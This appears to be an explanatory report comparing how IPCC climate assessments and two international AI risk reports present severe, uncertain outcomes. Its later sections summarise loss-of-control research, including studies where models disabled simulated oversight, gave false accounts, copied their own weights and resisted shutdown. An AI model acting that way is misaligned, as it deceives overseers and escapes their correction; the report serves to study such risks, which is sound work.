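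After 2100 the chance of 4°C rises quickly. Hausfather estimates that it reaches about 25% by 2150 under the Medium scenario and 60% under High, with a 20% chance of 5°C under High. He and the journalist David Wallace-Wells used such figures in a *New York Times* op-ed in September 2026, arguing that worst-case warming was still "on the table". Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, accused them of bringing RCP8.5 back in disguise. He points out that total emissions under High by 2150 are about the same as RCP8.5's by 2100. He also notes that energy models produced the scenarios only up to 2100, and that their creators added simple extensions beyond that date to explore how the climate behaves over centuries.

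Pielke is right about the extensions. A 25% chance of 4°C under "current policies" assumes that policies stay unchanged for 125 years, with another 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted between 2100 and 2150. The odds are also rough, since in a blog post accompanying the op-ed Hausfather gave 70% and 30% for the High scenario instead of 60% and 20%. But warming continues until net emissions reach zero, and some children born today will be alive after 2100. The figures for 2150 are a useful warning about delay, as long as nobody presents them as a forecast.

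### The White House and RCP8.5

On 16 May 2026, President Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections under RCP8.5 were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a list of proposals for Trump's second term, had already urged the government to stop using climate scenarios based on RCP8.5. In May 2025, a White House executive order cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science.

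Scientists answered that Trump had misunderstood both the scenarios and the IPCC. In *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (2026), Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University told FactCheck.org that scenarios are "'what-if' pictures of the future", not predictions. Van Vuuren said that considering an unattractive outcome is not a mistake just because it doesn't happen. The IPCC said in a statement that it neither produced nor owned the scenarios. A White House spokeswoman replied that climate activists were still wrong and the president was still right.

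Trump's post was factually wrong, but these answers do not rebut all of the criticism. The IPCC did not write RCP8.5, but it decided how much space to give it. Scenarios are not predictions, but a scientist who calls one "business as usual" invites people to read it as one. The executive order was worded more carefully than the post. It said that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome, and Hausfather and Glen Peters had given that warning in *Nature* in 2020.

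### What harm did the emphasis do?

Treating a worst case as the expected case inflates estimates of damage. If damage grows with the square of warming, a study that uses 4.7°C instead of 2.9°C will estimate about 2.6 times as much damage. Anyone who takes that as the damage expected under current policies could spend far too much on adaptation. The same study might still be a reasonable stress test for a dam or sea wall.

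Burgess thinks most researchers who misused RCP8.5 did so innocently. In Guided Civic Revival's *Thank you for your attention to this (RCP8.5) matter*, he says scientists took scenarios "off the shelf" without knowing what was in them, and that fisheries researchers were surprised when he explained. He is more critical of journals that still publish headline findings based on RCP8.5. He considers the worst of these findings to be those that use "SSP3-8.5", which combines the poverty of one scenario with the emissions of another. He also rejects the claim that retiring RCP8.5 changes little because lower scenarios have the same impacts. He says researchers need to revise old findings and policy advice.

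Pielke goes further, and overgeneralizes, when he writes that tens of thousands of papers, along with government policies, rest on "a foundation of sand". A paper that used RCP8.5 to study what happens to a coral reef at 2°C or 3°C is still useful if readers know the temperature, even though its date for reaching that temperature will be wrong. The problem is most serious for papers that report what will happen "by 2100 without action".

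Hausfather, Peters and Forster point out that the IPCC's estimates of risk at any given temperature have risen, so lower warming does not mean proportionately lower damage. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the danger has passed, but the mislabelling is still wrong, because a risk that appears at 3°C should be reported as a risk at 3°C.

The loss of trust is harder to measure. The White House included a true statement about RCP8.5 among false ones, which it could not have done if scientists had labelled the scenario correctly. But opponents of climate policy were already attacking the IPCC in the 1990s, long before RCP8.5 existed, and would probably have found something else to criticize.

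Neglecting high warming could also do harm, though less visibly. If the climate turns out to be very sensitive, governments will need to know how food supplies and fragile states cope with 4°C of warming. Most papers on RCP8.5 do not cover this, so publishing more or fewer of them would not fill the gap.

The old scenarios will probably remain prominent in the next report on impacts. Researchers need the climate models' results before they can study effects on crops, health or cities, and many of those studies came too late for the impacts volume of the Sixth Assessment. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect time to be short again. If it is, the Seventh Assessment will have to rely heavily on papers that use a scenario that researchers in the field have retired.

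## How did the Sixth Assessment Report present unlikely but severe outcomes?

In the preface to the Sixth Assessment's 2021 physical-science volume, the IPCC listed "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" and "physical climate storylines" among the volume's new topics. In the volume's Technical Summary, which governments did not approve line by line, the IPCC conceded that its earlier reports had "largely focused" on the very likely range of warming, and accepted that a full risk assessment must also consider larger changes that are unlikely but possible. Oppenheimer and colleagues had asked for much the same thing in 2007.

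### What a storyline is

Theodore Shepherd of the University of Reading and colleagues set out the method in *Storylines* (2018). They define a storyline as a physically self-consistent course of past events or plausible future ones. They ask what would have to happen for the outcome to occur and whether each step is plausible, without assigning the storyline a probability in advance.

A hypothetical harbour city has drainage pumps that will fail if the sea rises by 1.5 metres. A forecaster would tell the city that the sea will probably rise by about 0.8 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. Someone writing a storyline would start from the pump failure and work backwards. For the sea to rise 1.5 metres by 2100, Antarctic ice shelves might have to break up decades earlier than expected, and the glaciers behind them would then have to speed up. Glaciologists can check each step against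 physics and satellite data. From the storyline, the city learns how its pumps could fail and which ice shelves to watch, but not how likely the failure is.

| Type of statement | Question it answers | Does it come with a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | What will probably happen? | Yes |
| Emissions scenario | What might people emit? | Usually not |
| Storyline | How could this outcome come about, and what would follow? | Not necessarily |
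| Worst case | How bad could it get? | Usually not, but it claims to be a limit |

A storyline normally assumes an emissions scenario and then describes one way the climate could respond, which need not be the worst. A storyline that ends with 2 metres of sea-level rise does not rule out 2.5 metres. Scientists can also write storylines about mild outcomes, or about how a past flood would have unfolded in a warmer climate.

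Shepherd and colleagues think people grasp a described event more easily than a probability. Storylines also avoid a problem with averages. If half the climate models make a region much wetter and half make it much drier, their average shows almost no change, which none of the models predicts. Two storylines, one wet and one dry, would be more useful to a farmer.

The method's weakness is that a detailed story can seem more probable than it is. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but can only lower the chance that all of it comes true. Authors also have to choose which stories to tell, and one who dislikes drama could choose mild ones.

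### The argument for assessing risk

Rowan Sutton, also then at Reading, argued in *Climate Science Needs to Take Risk Assessment Much More Seriously* (2019), and in a shorter paper the year before, that physical scientists had organised their assessments around the most likely outcomes. But risk also depends on impact, so a very high climate sensitivity may matter more than the best estimate even though it is less likely. Sutton therefore wanted the physical-science volume to assess high-impact outcomes whenever they were physically plausible, even if nobody could calculate their probability.

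Physical scientists don't necessarily know which outcomes do the most harm. A decade of failed monsoons, for example, could hurt a country more than an extra degree of global warming. These scientists need the working group on impacts to tell them what to look for, but the IPCC's working groups write their volumes largely in parallel.

The IPCC adopted part of Sutton's argument. It labels a climate sensitivity above 5°C "low-likelihood, high warming" and one below 2°C "low-likelihood, low warming" in a diagram in the Technical Summary. The two are about equally likely if the probability outside the very likely range is split evenly between them. Yet the summary has a two-page box on high warming and nothing similar on low warming, which makes sense only if the IPCC considered harm as well as likelihood.

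The first chapter also includes a diagram showing how likelihood and harm combine. For each emissions scenario, it takes a low, a middle and a high climate sensitivity and colours every year from 2020 to 2090 by the level of risk reached. This shows how much sooner high risk levels are reached if climate sensitivity is high. The diagram leaves out how vulnerable societies would be in each scenario, so it falls some way short of a full risk assessment.

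### Low probability or unknown probability?

The IPCC's definition of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes covers those whose probability is "low or not well known". After governments approved the Summary for Policymakers, the IPCC changed the first word of the Technical Summary's definition from "Events" to "Outcomes/events" to match the approved text, according to a list of corrections to its *Climate Change 2021* (2021). The change is harmless and arguably an improvement, because ice melting over centuries is hard to describe as an event.

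The bigger problem is that the category mixes very different states of knowledge, as the examples from Allan and colleagues show.

| Outcome | What the IPCC could say about its probability |
|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity above 5°C | About 5% at most, if the two tails are equal |
| Abrupt collapse of the Atlantic circulation before 2100 | Medium confidence that it will not happen |
| Rapid Antarctic ice loss through instability | No reliable estimate |
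| Several large volcanic eruptions within a few decades | Unpredictable, though single large eruptions happen about twice a century |

The label "low-likelihood" is accurate for the first of these, but nobody knows whether it is accurate for the third. The definition appears only in a footnote, and the summary's main statement on the subject, which many readers will see first, doesn't link to it. That statement lists ice-sheet collapse among "low-likelihood outcomes" that "cannot be ruled out". A minister who reads only this will reasonably conclude that scientists estimated the chance of collapse and found it small.

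The 2001 report had the same fault in its treatment of large discontinuities. The 2021 report did, however, state with high confidence that the probability of such outcomes rises with warming, so governments know that limiting warming reduces the risk even where nobody can measure it.

### The high-warming storylines

Several of the latest climate models warm more than the evidence as a whole supports, mainly because clouds amplify warming more strongly in them than in the previous generation of models. The IPCC corrected for this in its main projections by combining the models with observations and its separate estimate of climate sensitivity. It used the hottest models in its high-warming storylines, as examples of what an unexpectedly sensitive climate might look like.

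For each scenario, the IPCC mapped three levels of warming. The first map scales the average pattern of all the models to match the best estimate of global warming. The second averages the five models whose global warming was closest to the top of the very likely range, and the third averages five models that warmed by more than that, as the IPCC explains beside the maps. Comparing the maps shows where an unexpectedly hot world would differ most from the expected one.

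The IPCC gives the global temperatures behind these maps relative to 1995–2014. Adding 0.85°C converts them to temperatures relative to pre-industrial levels. The regional figures in the table come from the Technical Summary.

| Change by 2081–2100, relative to recent decades | Low emissions (SSP1-2.6) | Very high emissions (SSP5-8.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming, best estimate | 0.9°C | 3.5°C |
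| Global warming, top of the very likely range | 1.5°C | 4.8°C |
| Land in the high-warming models | 2–3°C over much of Eurasia and North America | More than 6°C over most land outside the tropics and parts of the Amazon |
| Arctic in the high-warming models | More than 4°C | More than 10°C |

The low-emissions column matters more now that very high emissions look implausible. The IPCC warns that even if the world keeps to a carbon budget that is likely to limit warming to 2°C, warming would reach 2.5°C or more in a high-warming storyline.

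The IPCC also explains that climate sensitivity could exceed 5°C only if clouds amplify warming strongly and reconstructions of past climates are substantially wrong. In addition, either air pollution must have hidden a good deal of past warming, or the pattern of ocean temperatures must shift in a way that strengthens future warming, or both. The IPCC judged each of these unlikely or very unlikely.

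The three conditions are connected, so the chance of all three is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. If clouds amplify warming strongly enough to make the climate very sensitive, then any reconstruction that points to a much lower sensitivity has to be wrong. Multiplying the probabilities would give about 4% (0.33³) if each condition had a 33% chance, the top of the IPCC's "unlikely" range, and 0.1% if each had a 10% chance. The IPCC was right not to publish such a figure. Its list of conditions is still valuable, because new evidence about clouds or air pollution would show whether the storyline was becoming more plausible.

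The storylines have technical weaknesses. Some of the latest models simulate more or less historical warming than was observed, so a hot model may be a poor guide to any real future. An average of five models is also not a storyline in Shepherd's strict sense, since it blends five courses of events into one that no model produced. Averaging works reasonably well for temperature, because the models consistently show the land and the Arctic warming fastest, but less well for rain, which depends heavily on winds. The IPCC notes that the hottest models tend to show a larger area of drying and larger regional changes in rainfall, but that the most severe change in rainfall does not always come with the most warming. A water engineer would therefore need separate storylines built around drought.

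### The sea-level storyline

The sea-level storyline covers processes the IPCC left out of its likely range. In it, ice shelves disintegrate early, both kinds of Antarctic instability begin abruptly and over a wide area, and Greenland melts faster than projected. The evidence for ice-cliff collapse has since weakened, but that collapse is only one part of the storyline.

| Year | Main range for very high emissions | With the poorly understood ice processes |
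|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.63–1.01 m | Approaching 2 m |
| 2150 | 1.0–1.9 m | Up to about 5 m |
| 2300 | 1.7–6.8 m | Up to 16 m |

The first two main ranges are likely ranges with medium confidence. The IPCC has low confidence in both figures for 2300 and in everything in the last column.

The range for 2150 assumes that ice will not flow to the sea any faster after 2100, which resembles the assumption made in 2007. This time, however, the IPCC answered the main criticism of the 2007 report by putting the alternative figure of 5 metres in the same paragraph, so readers can see how much the assumption affects the projection.

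The summary gives very likely ranges (at least 90%) for temperature but only likely ranges (at least 66%) for sea level, because the IPCC could not estimate the rest of the sea level distribution. The sea level range therefore leaves out more of the upper tail, even though that tail is the less certain of the two. A planner who treats the two ranges alike will prepare for a smaller share of the possible sea level rise than of the possible warming.

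The IPCC also asked when the sea will reach a given height, rather than how high it will be in a given year. This suits sea level because the sea will eventually reach some high levels. Allan and colleagues project, with low confidence, that it will rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5°C. If so, a 2-metre rise by 2100 would be one the world may face anyway, but many centuries earlier. A port can then plan to build each stage of its defences when the sea reaches a certain height, and use the storyline to judge how little time it might have between stages.

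### What governments saw

The Summary for Policymakers includes the 2-metre and 5-metre figures in its text and has a short section on low-likelihood outcomes. It shows the extreme sea level rise by 2300 only as a dashed arrow on a chart, although the IPCC did mention a rise of more than 15 metres in the text of the summary of its 2023 synthesis report.

The summary leaves out more of the detail on the high-warming storylines. It states that warming could exceed the very likely range even with low emissions, and that the impacts could be very large. It omits the temperatures for land and the Arctic, the conditions for a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and the warning that a 2°C carbon budget could lead to 2.5°C. The summary gives carbon budgets for several probabilities of success, so a careful reader can work out that a budget with a 67% chance of success has up to a 33% chance of failure,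 but not how far warming could exceed the target if it fails.

The 2.5°C warning appears in the report but not in the summary, where most policymakers will look for it. The list of corrections cannot show who decided to leave it out, because it covers only changes that brought the rest of the volume into line with the summary. The authors may never have proposed the sentence for the summary, so researchers would have to compare the successive drafts before blaming governments.

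### Can anyone plan without odds?

A storyline describes a severe outcome, but many decisions also depend on how probable that outcome is. Suppose a city can spend €100 million now on foundations strong enough for a higher flood barrier, which will save €2 billion if the sea rises by 2 metres. Ignoring other benefits and the timing of the costs, the foundations are worth building if the chance of a 2-metre rise is above 5% (100 ÷ 2,000). The city only needs to know whether the chance is above 5%, but it cannot work that out from a statement that such a rise "cannot be ruled out".

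Defenders of the IPCC's approach reasonably reply that any probability would have been invented. DeConto and his colleagues cut their own estimate of Antarctic ice loss by about two-thirds within five years. If the IPCC had printed a probability based on the first estimate, engineers would have used it in their calculations and forgotten the caveats. They would then have had to redo those calculations after the revision, and might have trusted the next number less. A storyline is less likely to mislead in this way because it contains no single figure to copy.

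Storylines can also include useful probabilities for an event's consequences without giving one for the event itself. Allan and colleagues write that if the Atlantic circulation collapsed, abrupt shifts in regional weather would be "very likely". The probability of collapse remains unsettled, but a ministry of agriculture can start preparing for a drier Europe or a weaker African monsoon. It could also look for measures that would be worth taking even without a collapse, such as more water storage.

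But the IPCC did publish something close to a probability. The figure of 5 metres by 2150 comes from projections that used structured expert judgement and a model in which ice cliffs collapse. The Technical Summary gives their 83rd percentile as 4.8 metres and their 95th as 5.4 metres. If those projections were right, there would be a 17% chance of more than 4.8 metres under very high emissions. Few people who read that a 5-metre rise "cannot be ruled out" would guess that the statement was based on a probability like that.

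The IPCC has low confidence in the methods behind the 17% figure, and the emissions scenario they used now looks implausible, so the figure is not a forecast. The argument against invented odds applies to giving a single official number, not to reporting each method's result with a plain statement of how little anyone trusts it. The IPCC reported the results this way in its charts and captions, and could have done so in the text of the summary with one more sentence.

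### The other two volumes

Risk assessment only works if the impacts and mitigation volumes build on the work on physical outcomes. The record of the WCRP and IPCC workshop in Paris in November 2025 contains some evidence that this began to happen. Thomas Stocker, who co-chaired the physical-science group for the Fifth Assessment, said that the 2021 volume's work on abrupt change had contributed to a more detailed diagram of large-scale risks in the impacts volume. Zelina Zaiton Ibrahim, a coordinating lead author for impacts, reported that terms such as "tipping", "low probability" and "high impact" had become much more common in that group's reports since the Fifth Assessment. However, as the dispute over counting temperatures shows, more frequent use of a word does not mean better analysis.

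The workshop's recommendations suggest what the Sixth Assessment still lacked. Participants wanted the next impacts volume to trace outcomes from the physical change through to crops, cities and the measures people could take, and to include risk diagrams drawn both with and without tipping events. They asked mitigation authors to consider whether hydropower, bioenergy and forests planted to absorb carbon would still work after a tipping event, and to revise carbon budgets for emissions not yet counted, such as those from extreme wildfires. These proposals are only indirect evidence of gaps in the Sixth Assessment, because a workshop would propose further work even if the last report had been thorough.

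The mitigation volume's categories are clearer evidence of a gap. Published in 2022, the volume sorted emissions pathways by their chance of staying below a temperature limit, and its main 2°C group required a chance above 67%. This is a sensible way to sort hundreds of pathways, but it gives only the probability of exceeding the limit, whereas the storylines describe how severe the unlikely outcomes would be. A negotiator would have to combine two volumes to learn that a pathway labelled 2°C could lead to 2.5°C or more.

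### Plans for the Seventh Assessment

The Seventh Assessment's physical-science volume will have a chapter on these outcomes for the first time. Governments agreed in early 2025 on its title, which includes "abrupt changes, low-likelihood high impact events and critical thresholds, including tipping points". Several countries had proposed a special report on tipping points. Stocker welcomed the chapter because the Sixth Assessment had covered the subject thoroughly but scattered it across its physical-science volume.

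The chapter's title mentions tipping points only after the word "including". Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, told the workshop that the reason was scientific, because the chapter had to be broad enough to cover high-impact events that may not involve tipping. The workshop's example was "the Blob", a vast marine heatwave in the north-east Pacific in 2013–2015. Simultaneous crop failures in several food-exporting regions would be another. Vautard's reason is a good one, though the governments that agreed to the wording could also have had political motives for playing tipping points down.

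The workshop took place from 26 to 28 November, just before the Seventh Assessment's authors first met. Its conclusions are those of the participants, and the IPCC has not endorsed them. Vautard began by asking the scientists to sort climate events into the IPCC's existing categories, to show how ambiguous the categories were.

Participants agreed that "low likelihood" gives the wrong impression that the IPCC assessed the probability and found it low. They proposed the term "high impact potential" (HIP) instead, for events that would have severe, large-scale consequences and whose probability is not well known. Scientists writing a separate assessment for the World Climate Research Programme use the term "high-impact unknown-likelihood" outcomes.

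The new name would correct the most misleading feature of the old one, but the proposed definition is too narrow because it covers only events whose probability is poorly known. A disaster with a well-established 1% chance would no longer fit, and a high climate sensitivity, whose probability the IPCC has estimated, might not fit either. Two labels, one for low probabilities and one for unknown ones, would be clearer. A more immediate problem is that the title governments agreed on nine months before the workshop contains the phrase the participants want to drop.

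The recommendations on storylines are more ambitious than anything in the Sixth Assessment. Participants suggested that all three working groups write the storylines together, comparing a world where the Amazon has died back or the Atlantic circulation has stopped with a world where that has not happened. They also proposed adding the climate after an Atlantic shutdown to the IPCC's online atlas, so that users could look up the consequences for a particular region. The ministry or the port would find that much more useful than a sentence in a summary.

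Some of the workshop's advice on communicating with the public was milder. One session recommended avoiding "abstract, catastrophic, doomsday scenarios" in favour of specific problems that seem manageable, and warned that panic can lead to inaction. Scientists can speak calmly about a danger and still assess it fully, but this advice would become a problem if authors also used it to decide which outcomes to assess.

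The same session listed two "big unanswered questions" about these events: when they might happen and how likely they are. Storylines can't be used to estimate how likely they are. The team preparing the World Climate Research Programme's assessment was considering a formal survey of expert judgement to capture the uncertainty about thresholds and risks. If the survey goes ahead, the scientists writing the Seventh Assessment could have estimates for more than ice sheets, and would again have to decide whether to show governments numbers in which they have little confidence.

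## How are international reports on AI risk written?

Two international bodies now assess research on artificial intelligence for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which had full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The other, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released a preliminary report in July 2026. Some of the worst outcomes they consider have never happened and nobody can calculate their probability, a difficulty IPCC authors also have when writing about ice sheets. Unlike the IPCC, neither body needs governments to approve its wording.

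### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared scientific report. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. His team wrote the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and then the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Both cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of tasks.

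AI advances too fast for a yearly report to keep up. The first edition covered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much stronger test results for a new model, o3, so Bengio added a note under his own name warning that AI had become more capable since his team finished writing. In October 2025 the team published an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) on capabilities and risks, and in November a second update on safeguards. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers evidence published before December 2025.

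More than 30 people, led by Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter heads, wrote the second edition. Together they had "full discretion" over its content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an Expert Advisory Panel. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

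Governments take part mainly through the Expert Advisory Panel. In 2025, 30 countries each nominated a member, as did the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some nominees were academics, and others worked for ministries. The American nominee came from the Department of Commerce. The 2026 list includes the other 29 countries but not the United States. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role as "technical feedback only". Ministers can also express their views in signed forewords, as British and Indian ministers did in 2026.

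The UK has a larger role than other governments. Besides choosing the Chair, it provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, by the report's Office of the Chair. Bengio wrote in 2025 that the UK had agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

The rules on dissent resemble the IPCC's. Under the procedures in the UK government's notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), writers should work towards consensus but explain where and why experts disagree, and they can note dissenting views. The rules on evidence are looser. The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed papers, but much AI research first appears as preprints or company documents. In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors accepted work that had not been peer-reviewed if it was of high quality. They looked, for example, for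 original work with clearly described methods, acknowledged limitations and good-faith answers to objections.

Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and dropped the first edition's separate treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, following a commitment member states made in 2024. It appointed the 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. They serve in a personal capacity and don't represent their governments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

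At least four other members had worked on the International AI Safety Report. Hoda Heidari helped write the 2025 edition, Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to its advisory panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers. The two bodies are separate institutions, but this overlap means their opinions are not fully independent.

The panel must issue a report every year. It finished the first, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), less than five months after its members' terms began, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. The members plan to add short briefs on particular subjects, and a fuller report will follow in 2027, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters article reprinted in The Standard.

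The panel also had "full discretion" over its text. Its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, without recommending policies. In a disclaimer, the members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "not unanimous". No member has to endorse every point, and readers can't tell from the disclaimer which findings anyone disputed.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
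|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors? | Elected scientific bureaus, mostly from nominations by governments and observer organisations | The UK government chose the Chair, who leads the writers | The UN General Assembly |
| Who has the final say on wording? | Authors for the chapters, governments for the summary | The writers, with ultimate responsibility resting on the Chair | The panel's members |
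| What can governments change? | Any sentence of the summary, by consensus | Nothing directly; their nominees comment on a draft | Nothing directly |
| How do authors record dissent? | They describe valid views that they cannot reconcile | They explain expert disagreements and can note dissenting views | They have a mandate to document disagreements; a disclaimer covers the members' own |
| What evidence do they admit? | Mainly peer-reviewed papers accepted by a closing date | High-quality work published by a closing date, with or without peer review | The "best available evidence" at publication |
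| How often do they report? | Every five to seven years | About once a year, with two updates in 2025 | Every year, with briefs in between |

The AI reports also lack the IPCC's split between chapters that governments accept and a summary that they approve. The same people control the summary and the body, so any difference between the two is the authors' own choice. The safety report's executive summary shrank from ten pages in 2025 to three in 2026, and the UN panel's is also three pages.

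### Loss of control

In the 2025 summary, Bengio and his co-authors defined loss of control as "hypothetical future scenarios" in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the 2026 summary is almost the same, but without the words "hypothetical future". The authors still call the scenarios "hypothesised" in the body, where they also set the slightly different test that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

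Neither summary includes a probability. In 2025 the authors wrote that some experts thought loss of control within the next several years implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it could be so severe. The introductions to the two editions contain nothing like the IPCC's likelihood scale, so readers have to guess what these words mean. If "likely" means at least 66%, as it does on the IPCC's scale, and "implausible" means less than 1%, the experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than 60.

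The 2026 summary leaves out this disagreement. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks but are improving in relevant areas, and that models have become better at detecting when someone is testing them. The statement that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly" appears only in the body of the report. The summary does include economists' disagreement about AI's effect on jobs.

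| Statement about loss of control | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | In the summary, as "hypothetical future scenarios" | In the summary, without those words |
| Today's systems | "Broad consensus" that they lack the necessary capabilities | They lack the capabilities but are improving |
| Experts disagree about the likelihood | Summary and body | Body only |
| It could lead to human extinction | Body only | Body only |
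| Numerical probability | None in the summary | None in the summary or the section |

Both editions use the word "extinction" in the section on loss of control. The 2025 edition reported that, according to some researchers, severe loss of control could marginalise or wipe out humanity, much as human control of the environment has threatened other species. It quoted a statement by several hundred researchers and company leaders that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". But it added that loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, and that researchers had described the path from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

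In 2026 Bengio and colleagues put marginalisation and extinction in the first key point at the start of the section. They also explain the sceptics' reasons more fully. Some experts think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. They call loss of control a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". This is close to the IPCC's low-likelihood, high-impact outcome in its broad sense, which includes outcomes whose probability is unknown.

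Instead of telling one detailed story, Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for losing control of AI:

1. AI systems become capable enough to undermine human control, for example by deceiving their overseers, carrying out long plans or copying themselves to other computers.
2. They tend to use those capabilities against people's intentions, either because someone instructs them to or because training has given them the wrong goals.
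3. People deploy them where they can do harm, such as in power grids or with access to cloud computing.

The second condition can arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained a simple AI system to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach a place rather than collect a coin. Bengio and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralisation".

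The 2025 report also discussed a theoretical argument that the 2026 section leaves out. Most goals are easier to achieve when nobody can interfere, so a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to escape supervision. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, for instance, can't do so if someone switches it off. Mathematical models support the argument, but the report warned that some key models wrongly assume, for simplicity, that a system is equally likely to learn any of the possible lessons from its training. The models therefore don't show that real systems are likely to behave this way.

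The 2026 edition has more laboratory evidence. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of their actions. In the same study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to a new server. But Bengio and colleagues stressed that models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also judged that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could not yet work alone for as long as loss of control would probably require. The length of tasks that agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

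Bengio and colleagues concentrate on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight. They leave most "passive" cases, in which people hand over so many decisions that they no longer have real control, to other parts of the report. They also include scenarios and forecasts of AI capabilities up to 2030, produced with the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The four OECD scenarios range from stagnation to faster progress, but they don't estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI.

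### Biological and chemical weapons

The safety report covers mass-casualty misuse mainly under biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 summary says that AI had "some ability" to give instructions for making known weapons and to help with problems in making them. In tests, one system sometimes wrote better plans for producing a biological weapon than experts who could search the internet. One company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". But the summary also says that a real attempt would still need "substantial additional resources and expertise".

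That reassurance is weaker in the 2026 summary. Bengio and colleagues write that it "remains difficult to assess" how much material barriers still hold people back. They report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because the companies could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Anthropic, for example, added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it had found no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold.

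The body of the report gives more detail. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Researchers also used a biological AI model to design a substantially altered virus that infects bacteria, not people.

Researchers measure the danger directly with "uplift studies", which compare people who use AI with people who have only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that AI without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues consider the earlier studies outdated and too small, and think their participants may not have been representative.

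Experts also disagree about what better test results mean in practice. Some think AI already makes weapons somewhat easier to develop than the internet alone does. Others reply that a novice would still have to obtain equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures. The disagreement is hard to settle because building a real weapon as a test could break national laws or international treaties, and governments classify much of the relevant data. Researchers therefore often test people on harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

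Neither summary estimates how probable an attack is or how many people it might kill.

### The UN panel's wording

The United Nations panel uses stronger language in its summary than the safety report does in its two summaries, neither of which contains the word "catastrophic". The panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but doesn't define the term or give a probability. Its examples of misuse by novices range from fraud and financial manipulation to biotechnology, without separating crimes that cost money from attacks that could kill thousands.

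In their summary, the panel's members write that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions. They add that agents already break instructions in some cases, and have done so in laboratories to avoid being shut down. The summary doesn't include a definition of loss of control or the statement that current systems lack the capabilities for it. It also doesn't mention extinction or any disagreement among experts about catastrophic outcomes.

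In the body of the report, the panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight is inadequate. It adds that AI companies reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress until people have to control systems that might outsmart them.

Bengio went further than either text in the press release. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The phrase "no scientific guarantees" in the panel's summary refers only to agents breaking instructions. But Reuters listed Bengio's remark among "details from the preliminary report", so readers could easily mistake it for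 a finding of all 40 members.

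## Does consensus pull AI risk reports away from catastrophic outcomes?

In July 2026 Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN panel on AI, told reporters that they were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they "don't drift toward the most alarming claim". The most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, according to an automatic UN transcript of the briefing. Brysse and colleagues suspected much the same of climate assessments, but they relied partly on scientists' memories from years later, while Ressa was describing her own report on the day it came out.

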